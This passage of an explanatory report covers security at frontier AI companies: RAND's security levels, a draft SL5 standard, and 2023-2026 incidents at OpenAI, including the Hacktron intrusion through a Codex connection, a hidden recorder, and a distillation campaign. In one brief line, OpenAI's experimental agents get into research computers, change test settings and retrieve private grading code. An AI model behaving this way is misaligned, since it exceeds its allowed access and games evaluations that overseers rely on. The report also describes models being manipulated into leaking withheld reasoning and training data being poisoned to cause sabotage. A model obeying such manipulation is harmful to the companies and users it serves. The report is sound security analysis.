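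The experts estimated how likely each method was to succeed in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. They largely agreed about hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spying and the abilities of leading states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminal groups but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

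RAND also explains that security teams can easily underestimate a state because they often judge a system by what it would cost to break into. A state that has already developed a tool can use it on the next target for very little. A company also can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. For example, guards at the data centre don't protect a copy of the weights left on a poorly secured server.

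### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND numbers operational capacities from OC1 to OC5 and the matching security levels from SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes the measures of the levels before it. The staffing and budgets below are for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access only to what a job requires; basic staff training |
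| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has less expertise but more access | Up to $1 million | Few copies, centrally managed; an interface that hampers copying; approval by several people |
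| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection; hardware only from extremely reliable sources; protection equal to that for top secret material |

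The security needed to keep model weights from a state depends on how badly the state wants them. The most capable countries can each run more than a hundred standard operations (OC4 in the table) a year, but they reserve top-priority operations (OC5) for a handful of targets. RAND expects SL4 to stop most OC4 operations. It is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

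SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good practice that any technology company might follow. SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders. The company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who work with them use software that lets them run or study the model but makes it hard to copy. Some experts thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

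At SL4, a company stops trusting ordinary software to enforce its most important rules and builds them into hardware. One example is a device that physically cannot send data faster than a set rate. Another is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of a chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

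Under SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. That exception is a serious weakness. RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so a company that sells access to its best model has to keep at least one copy where such a state might reach it.

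Higher security levels also need more redundancy, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These numbers are informed judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

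### Slowing a thief down

Limits on outgoing data are useful because weights files are large. If a model's weights are one trillion numbers, called parameters, stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, sending the file out takes at least nine days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about three months.

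The limit slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it, but doesn't stop it. If copying the weights takes nine days, the company has nine days to catch the thief. Three months gives it a much better chance, and by then newer models may have overtaken the stolen one. Thieves can shorten the wait by shrinking the file. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the time, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. The limit also protects smaller models less. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file the size of gpt-oss-120b's would take under 15 hours.

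The model's legitimate output has to fit under the same limit. At about four characters per token, 10 megabits a second could carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough to answer a few thousand people at once. That would be enough for a research lab but not for ChatGPT. If a service needed 10 gigabits a second, a thief who hid the weights in one per cent of its traffic would have the whole terabyte in less than a day.

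The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an excellent defence that would barely affect legitimate use, and others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right, but about different copies of a model, since one copy may serve a few hundred researchers and another millions of customers.

Anthropic adopted the idea of limiting the rate of outgoing traffic in the protections it announced in May 2025. It said that with such limits, the size of the weights could "create a security advantage", according to an extract on the website AI for Less Suffering.

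Limiting outbound bandwidth can help protect weights, but it doesn't protect the algorithmic insights used to make them. A 2,000-character message describing a training method is only about 16,000 bits, so even at 1 megabit a second it gets out almost instantly.

### Protecting what people know

RAND first published a scale for insights on 20 July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the earlier report. That scale is the closest published standard for what OpenAI lost in 2023. The new report lists 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories, including 38 from the work on weights and six new ones. Most of the new ones involve watching or listening to employees, getting them to talk, or exploiting what they know after they leave.

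The 20 experts who took part rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A state may not need its most advanced techniques if a company has made such mistakes.

The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five grades of attacker. They add to weight protection rather than replace it, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model.

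ISL1 adds only a few measures, such as software that watches important computers for signs of intrusion. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company makes this formal by labelling documents according to sensitivity and dividing its research into compartments with separate access lists. It also bans personal devices from AI research and looks for unusual behaviour by employees.

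ISL4 uses encryption to separate the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company sees only one area of research. It also calls for strict rules on foreign travel and rooms shielded against eavesdropping. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the protected insights from home. The company may also need living quarters on site.

If most of OpenAI's staff could read the forum the hacker entered in 2023, the company was not following even the informal need-to-know practice of ISL2. The Times did not report how many people had access. With ISL3 compartments, a hacker who took over one employee's account would have seen only what that employee was allowed to see. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published these levels three years after the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have ignored them.

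A company might reasonably choose different security levels for weights and insights. In the study's example, a developer protects its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That could make sense for a company whose methods will soon be public anyway, but it would be a poor choice if the main worry were a state with plenty of chips and engineers.

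AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show engineers material from projects they don't have permission to see. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's systems, but a local assistant with too much access would cause the same problem.

The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels and on the importance of compartments, but they disagreed about the physical measures. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against a state.

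### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 report listed measures for SL5 but left much of the engineering to others. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has started that work. Its members include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They want AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

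The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. It thanks security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions but says they do not necessarily endorse it.

The draft starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world, where the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Engineers cannot experiment with code inside an enclave. Each program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run there.

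Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft treats this as the last barrier if all others fail. It also suggests ways to work within the cap, such as sending a model's answer without its written reasoning. The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. The draft says a company would need other controls if it weren't.

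The physical rules are similar to those for rooms where governments handle secrets. The secure areas have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. At least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and they must escort anyone who lacks that vetting.

No outside customer could use a model on this network. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the best models at that stage to be worth more as researchers inside the company than as products.

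Some of the draft's requirements may be impossible to meet. It is unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a leading state. If it cannot, companies may be unable to train a model across several data centres, because they could not send the necessary data over a network. One idea, which the draft calls speculative, is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day.

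Today's chips are also not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area in a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial makers do not design these protections to withstand physical attack. Chip companies need years to develop new security features, so AI developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

The draft also offers no reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in training data, which an attacker could use to make a model leak secrets or sabotage research. It calls for companies to hold all outside data in a separate area for screening, but states that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

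### Where the leading companies stand

No leading AI developer appears to have reached SL5, and public estimates of the levels they have reached are rare. The broadest comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. She estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have been starting on some SL4 measures, and that a few companies were much further behind.

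Thiergart knew these companies well but was giving an informal impression. She did not say which companies were at each level, and her estimate is now eighteen months old. It may also have been too high, because she said in the same talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so any company where that happened had not fully met SL2.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were similarly tentative in July 2026. They thought most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower insight levels, but they did not audit any of them.

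Anthropic has published more about its security aims than about where it stands on RAND's scale. It uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which match protections to a model's abilities. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it intends its ASL-3 protections to keep weights safe from most attackers, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

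Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as senior as a leading researcher, so ASL-3 may have been weaker on this point. The gap may have narrowed since then. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 version of the policy required protection against insider threats and recommended that the whole industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive.

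That version also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not put the necessary SL4 protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now presents SL4 as a recommendation for the industry. GovAI notes that the company did not weaken any protection it already had.

Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind less careful companies. The argument has some merit, because a state can steal from whichever leading company has the worst security. But it is weaker for the company with the best model, which a thief cannot get anywhere else. The change also lets Anthropic keep developing models without SL4 if its competitors do not adopt SL4.

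In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to test how much they would slow its staff, although it had not focused on the physical security they would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The company's broader programme of security improvements has a target date of 1 July 2027. But Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 draft is meant for that situation, which could arrive a year or more before the draft's own target date.

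### What better security costs

Anthropic has given an unusually concrete account of what a large security push required. In April 2026 its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to help. Product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

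This work reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. These are conventional measures, mostly from the middle of RAND's scale. Anthropic had to interrupt much of its product work to make them despite its resources, so reaching SL5 would be far more disruptive.

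The push also delayed Anthropic's work on isolation. The company moved its prototype deadline from May to September to fix more ordinary weaknesses first. This fits RAND's general advice to get one security level working well before spending heavily on the next. But RAND also advised companies in a hurry, which may well include Anthropic, to start early on measures that take years.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks until January, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay and said that no incident had prompted it.

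In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to deal with the risks, but that stopping altogether would be neither possible nor desirable. One reason he gives for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Theft is a particular problem for his plan because a state that stole the weights would benefit from his company's work without having to slow down itself.

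Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary access, correct faulty settings and test new monitoring, but much too short to put up shielded buildings or get new features into chips. The delay may have moved Anthropic some way up RAND's scale, but it cannot have been enough to reach SL5.

The highest levels would also slow research for as long as they were in force. Engineers who must wait for approval to run code try fewer ideas, and researchers in separate compartments may repeat each other's failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with research more when protecting insights than when protecting weights, because restricting what people know affects far more of their daily work than restricting access to a file.

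The experts consulted largely agreed about how large these costs were, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense. Both those who wanted strict security and those who worried about the expense accepted that it would be expensive and that a state was hard to stop without it.

### Why SL5 may need a government

Several specialists who have studied SL5 think no company can reach it alone. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart went further in her 2025 talk, saying that SL5, unlike the lower levels, will require industry and government to work together. The 2026 draft standard leaves open whether private vetting could be good enough and invites evidence either way.

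Governments control some security resources that companies cannot easily buy. They can give contractors access to security clearances, which involve much deeper checks than private employers can usually make. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption equipment to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get that equipment. Private companies can use a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing only when they are working on a government contract.

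But government methods may not suit AI companies. Thiergart said that American security clearances took too long and that many of the companies' technical staff, perhaps including some they could not replace, were not US citizens. She thought the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would slow research unacceptably. Moving engineers to remote data centres would also be difficult, because "none of them want to do that".

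She suggested adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary. Governments could also encourage companies to invest in security, for example by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to those that reached a certain level. Intelligence agencies could test a company's defences by trying to break in.

Even a government's full help would not guarantee success. Several US intelligence agencies are on RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. RAND's analysis mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state. A company that relied on its own government for vetting, encryption equipment and chips would find it very hard to keep its weights from that government.

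## How well has OpenAI's security held since 2023?

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen model weights from OpenAI, but its code and offices have been less secure. In July 2026, three outside researchers reached the company's main internal code repository in under three days. That September, somebody hid a recorder in a room where its executives hold meetings. By then OpenAI had spent more than two years adding protections, several of them meant to stop spies.

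### A committee and a general

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the company dissolved its superalignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped review his own company's precautions. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent committee of directors, without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay model releases over safety concerns.

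After the committee's first review, OpenAI said it would divide internal information more strictly and hire more people so its security teams could work around the clock. Dividing information addresses a weakness that the 2023 intrusion exposed.

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024, the month of Aschenbrenner's podcast interview and a few weeks before the New York Times reported the 2023 intrusion. He is a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, so he knows a great deal about how states break into networks. But directors don't run security teams, and the committee meets in private, so outsiders can't tell which of OpenAI's protections came from Nakasone or his colleagues.

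### Fingerprints and "tents"

By mid-2025, new security rules had changed how OpenAI's staff worked. The Financial Times reported in July that the company had been tightening security since 2024, and had sped up the effort after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

Under a policy called information tenting, only people assigned to a sensitive project could know its details. Staff working on o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. RAND recommends compartments like these at the third level of its scale for protecting insights.

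The newspaper reported that OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on computers disconnected from other networks. It blocked unapproved internet connections and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors. Anthropic made a similar change to outgoing traffic on its computing clusters in 2026, so OpenAI may have adopted this measure before its competitor.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Citing a later Financial Times report, Constantin wrote that OpenAI had also recruited from the CIA. Its offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces", and its public and private meeting rooms have different access rules. It is unclear how many former CIA officers work there or what they do.

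Competitors have taken similar steps. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its own staff for risks. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such precautions mainly protect against insiders and visitors, whom better network security cannot stop.

### The Preparedness Framework

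OpenAI's written commitments on security are in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models capable of severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, promised tighter security for models that reached a "high" level of risk or that OpenAI expected to reach it.

A revised version from April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reached the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and it then needed security controls to match. It reached the "Critical" threshold if it would create a new kind of threat, in which case OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

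The controls for High models included limiting people's access to what they needed, several layers of defence, monitoring for intruders and outside testing. These are sensible, but OpenAI did not tie them to a level on RAND's scale, so outsiders cannot check whether they should be enough to stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI also kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

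In July 2025, OpenAI treated a product as having High capability for the first time, because ChatGPT agent might help someone develop biological weapons. The stricter security requirements had therefore applied to at least one OpenAI model for a year before the incidents of 2026.

### From a public forum to the code store

The researchers who reached OpenAI's code store work for Hacktron, a security startup. They started at OpenAI's public community forum, where customers discuss its products. Customers and employees could log in with their OpenAI accounts. The 2023 intrusion involved a separate forum for staff.

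On 25 July 2026, researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining a flaw in the forum's software with a mistake in OpenAI's login system, according to *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026). One of these employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers proved they had got in by using that connection to propose a harmless change to the internal monorepo, and then stopped. They published their findings on 13 September.

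Plumb (2026) reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they got from the first flaw to the code store in less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. They thought the employees' accounts might also have given them access to Slack messages and emails, because people can connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex.

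OpenAI fixed its part of the problem quickly, confirming the fix about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it. It is unclear whether the company's monitoring had detected the intrusion before then, or whether OpenAI checked if anyone else had already used the same route. The company did not respond to Plumb's request for comment.

No sensitive information is known to have left OpenAI, so this was a successful test rather than a theft. The result is still worrying, because a criminal or a spy would not have stopped. The work took three people under three days, which is much closer to the second step of RAND's scale of attackers, a lone professional, than to a state. The comparison is imperfect because the Hacktron team were specialists and because RAND drew up its scale in 2024, when AI models could do much less of an attacker's work.

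The route depended as much on a coding agent's access to the company's code as on faulty software. An employee had good reason to grant that access, because the agent is of little use without it. But whoever controlled the employee's ChatGPT account could then use the agent's access too. In Plumb's article, Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, advised companies to find out which login each agent uses and everything that login can reach.

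### Who could read the monorepo?

How much a thief could have learned depends on what OpenAI keeps in the monorepo, which is disputed. The five people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI had stored most of its code there, AsiaOne reported. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material.

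The researchers' proposed change was number 1,186,742, which gives an idea of the scale, since GitHub numbers a repository's proposed changes and discussion threads in one sequence.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said it also keeps some of its code, its model weights and other critical details of its models outside the monorepo. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

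Both accounts could be true. As far as the reporting shows, the five people did not say the monorepo held weights, and OpenAI said only that "much" of its most sensitive work was elsewhere. OpenAI's reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic insights, because the code that filters training text or starts a training run can reveal a valuable method even if the finished model is on another system.

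The way GitHub works supports the employees' complaint. Plumb explained that its read permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company cannot use them to show an engineer one folder and hide another. The company can require approval before changes take effect, which makes sabotage harder but doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the code.

Moving sensitive projects into separate stores solves this problem, and Avakian recommended it for code with very different security needs. The remaining disagreement is about how much OpenAI has moved and when. OpenAI has not disclosed how many employees can read the monorepo or which training methods someone could work out from it.

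### The recorder in the conference room

OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a San Francisco meeting room on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

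OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to an employee, ABC News reported. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. OpenAI fired him.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one offence, which covers both using a device to listen in on people's conversations and trying to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

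The criminal complaint relies partly on security camera footage showing Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the recorder. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recording device in another room.

Prosecutors allege that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that Reuters described. The government also says he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build an encrypted recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. If that is true, building the device, which OpenAI called sophisticated, did not take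 the resources of an intelligence service.

The evidence of a link to the Saudi government is much weaker than the allegations about the recorder. Prosecutors said Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with a member of the royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also said a Saudi military official paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and young son used to leave the United States the day after his arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). These contacts could fit a spying operation, or a wealthy investor courting an engineer and a government helping a jailed citizen's family.

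Alfozan's lawyers disputed that he had been about to flee. They said he bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the family planned to spend his paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had an interview for American citizenship in November. These details make a planned escape seem less likely but don't explain the recorder.

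Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan on 19 October. Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay the entire bond, since Alfozan would then lose nothing by fleeing. On 24 November Tse changed course, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California.

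The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Judge Tse was deciding whether Alfozan could safely await trial at home, not whether he had planted the recorder. A jury may have to decide that at his trial, which another judge has set for 20 January 2027.

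The incident reflects both well and badly on OpenAI's security, whoever is responsible. Staff found the recorder within about two days, although the company has not said whether they were searching for such devices or found it by chance. But somebody had been able to leave it in an executive meeting room, even though the company had reportedly installed fingerprint scanners more than a year earlier. If the allegations are true, an ordinary engineer could also use an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet foreign ministers.

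Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. They may have been thinking of OpenAI as it was when they left, and the company may have improved since.

It is unclear what the recorder captured, or whether anyone listened to it. Two days of meetings could have included discussion of an unreleased model or nothing a competitor would want. OpenAI said it had "no indications" of stolen weights, source code or customer data, but did not mention conversations, the apparent target.

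### The distillation campaign

On the day the recorder was found, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to copy its models' abilities through distillation. The operators tried to collect what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the record a model produces as it works through a problem. They sent requests to the models, as customers do, so they did not need to break into OpenAI's offices or code store.

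OpenAI withholds the record of a model's reasoning from the final answer, partly because it is useful to competitors. The reasoning behind an answer to a mathematics problem gives a competitor's model a method for reaching results, rather than a single result to imitate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest known activity to the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced the withheld reasoning.

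The incident was a failure of one safeguard. OpenAI said the operators did not break its encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to users' stored conversations. The phrase "encryption bypass" in the title of Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, is consistent with that account, because a person can get around encryption without breaking it if a model repeats the protected text.

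Johnson reported that OpenAI blamed parts of the campaign on people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but offered no hard evidence. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the evidence private, since publishing it could show the operators how to avoid detection. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgement of who was responsible, much as they did with the 2023 hacker.

Anthropic had already made a similar accusation in February 2026 against Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic's accusation makes OpenAI's more plausible, though both accusers compete with Moonshot.

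American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of distillation in September. China's commerce ministry rejected their allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a common, neutral technique. OpenAI made its claim about Moonshot three weeks later, so the ministry was not responding to it.

Better protection for stored weights would not have prevented this distillation campaign. A company that sells access to a model can only make distillation slower and more expensive. The American agencies recommended doing so by closing suspicious accounts, changing the model's responses when the company suspects copying, and sharing information with other developers. OpenAI had been worrying about distillation since at least early 2025, so the campaign did not catch it unprepared. OpenAI has not publicly established how much reasoning the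 operators collected before it stopped them.

### Moving engineers and inviting outsiders

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 appear to have changed OpenAI's priorities. Hacktron's intrusion and the start of the distillation campaign both came that summer. OpenAI says that in July some of its own experimental agents also got into its research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code. In August, Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

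OpenAI has not said how many engineers were involved, listed their targets or given an end date, so the effort is hard to compare with Anthropic's that spring. If the source is right, the reassignment took production engineers away from running and improving services such as ChatGPT.

Engineers who joined the effort in August could not have fixed years of problems by the end of September. The recorder is a poor test of their work, especially since they were probably working on software rather than meeting rooms. Hacktron got in before they were reassigned, so its intrusion is evidence about the older defences.

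On 2 November OpenAI announced a security sprint, a short period of concentrated work in which researchers from an outside organisation, Cathedral Systems, would work with its teams and models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). Reuters published its investigation into employees' complaints the next day. OpenAI may have wanted to get its own news out first, but it had probably been arranging the project for some time.

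Outside researchers can be useful because they don't share the company's assumptions about which systems are safe. Hacktron went through a customer forum, which a security team might have treated as less important than the systems holding code. The sprint's usefulness will depend on what OpenAI lets the researchers test and whether it fixes what they find. A month after the announcement, it is too early to judge the results.

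### What the intruders reached

The table covers the 2023 intrusion, the separate incident Aschenbrenner described, and the four main incidents of 2026. "Conversations" means OpenAI staff's spoken or written conversations.

| Incident | Who was responsible | Insights | Code | Conversations | Public evidence of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forum, early 2023 | A hacker; executives believed a private individual | Design details taken | Reportedly not | Yes, in writing | None |
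| "Major security incident", probably 2023 or early 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Distillation campaign, from July 2026 | Partly people linked to Moonshot, according to OpenAI | Indirectly, through the models' reasoning | None reported | None reported | None |
| OpenAI's own agents, July 2026 | Experimental AI agents | Unknown | Private grading code | None reported | None |
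| Hacktron, July 2026 | Security researchers | Possibly within reach | Store reached, but source code not read | Possibly within reach | None |
| Conference room recorder, September 2026 | An engineer is charged and pleads not guilty | Possibly recorded | OpenAI has no indication of theft | Possibly recorded | None |

The incidents fit RAND's view that insights are harder to protect than model weights. The intruders mostly reached places where people work together, such as a forum, a code repository and a meeting room.

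The last column is encouraging, but it would probably look the same if a skilled state had secretly copied a model. Only OpenAI can search most of the relevant logs, and American law would not necessarily require it to disclose a theft that hurt nobody. There may also have been an opportunity for such a theft, if William Saunders's testimony about GPT-4 was accurate.

The distillation campaign is a small piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour. Anyone who had stolen the weights of the models involved could have run them privately and read their reasoning in full. The operators instead spent weeks trying to extract that reasoning through OpenAI's service, which suggests they did not have the weights. This is not evidence about what other groups may have.

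## Do these episodes show that AI companies are too careless?

Some people drew a general lesson from the 2023 intrusion and the firing. Eight days after the New York Times report, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) that if one hacker could get into OpenAI, then China, North Korea or a team of thieves probably could too. It thought the theft of advanced AI was "only a matter of time". It also concluded that the company "cannot be trusted to own up to the consequences of their mistakes", because OpenAI had not told the government about the breach.

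Mowshowitz, who worries that AI could cause human extinction, used the firing in a similar way. He wrote that if Aschenbrenner's account was true, OpenAI had treated its own board as "an enemy who should not be informed" about security problems. He also warned readers that they had heard only one side.

Together these complaints make an argument in four steps:

1. A weak attacker got into OpenAI's internal systems.
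2. The company kept quiet about it.
3. It punished the person who warned that its security was inadequate.
4. So OpenAI, and companies like it, will fail to take enough care when the stakes are higher.

### A weak attacker got in

RAND grades attackers from OC1, an amateur, to OC5, a leading state's top-priority operation. If OpenAI's executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, the intrusion probably belongs at OC1 or OC2. The choice between them depends on how the hacker got in, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

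The rating is only as reliable as the executives' belief. States also use easy methods when they work, so a simple break-in doesn't rule out a state attacker.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence about the security of the model weights. According to The Star, the hacker did not get into the systems that held the models. The hacker may never have tried, or those systems may have kept the hacker out. Even then, they would have stopped only one weak attacker and might still have failed against a state. William Saunders's testimony about GPT-4 is better evidence for the claim that OpenAI's weights were vulnerable in that period, because it was about access to the models themselves.

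Careful organisations also suffer break-ins, as RAND's list of victims shows. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company has a 60 per cent chance of an intrusion like this one over a few years, and a careful company has a 30 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should, after learning of such an intrusion, think it 67 per cent likely to be careless. That is a substantial change, but it leaves a one in three chance that the company was careful and unlucky.

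### The company kept quiet

OpenAI kept the breach from the public and the FBI, but it told its staff and its board. Hiding it from the board would have been much stronger evidence of carelessness, because the directors could order improvements, whereas a company can be secretive towards outsiders and still have excellent security.

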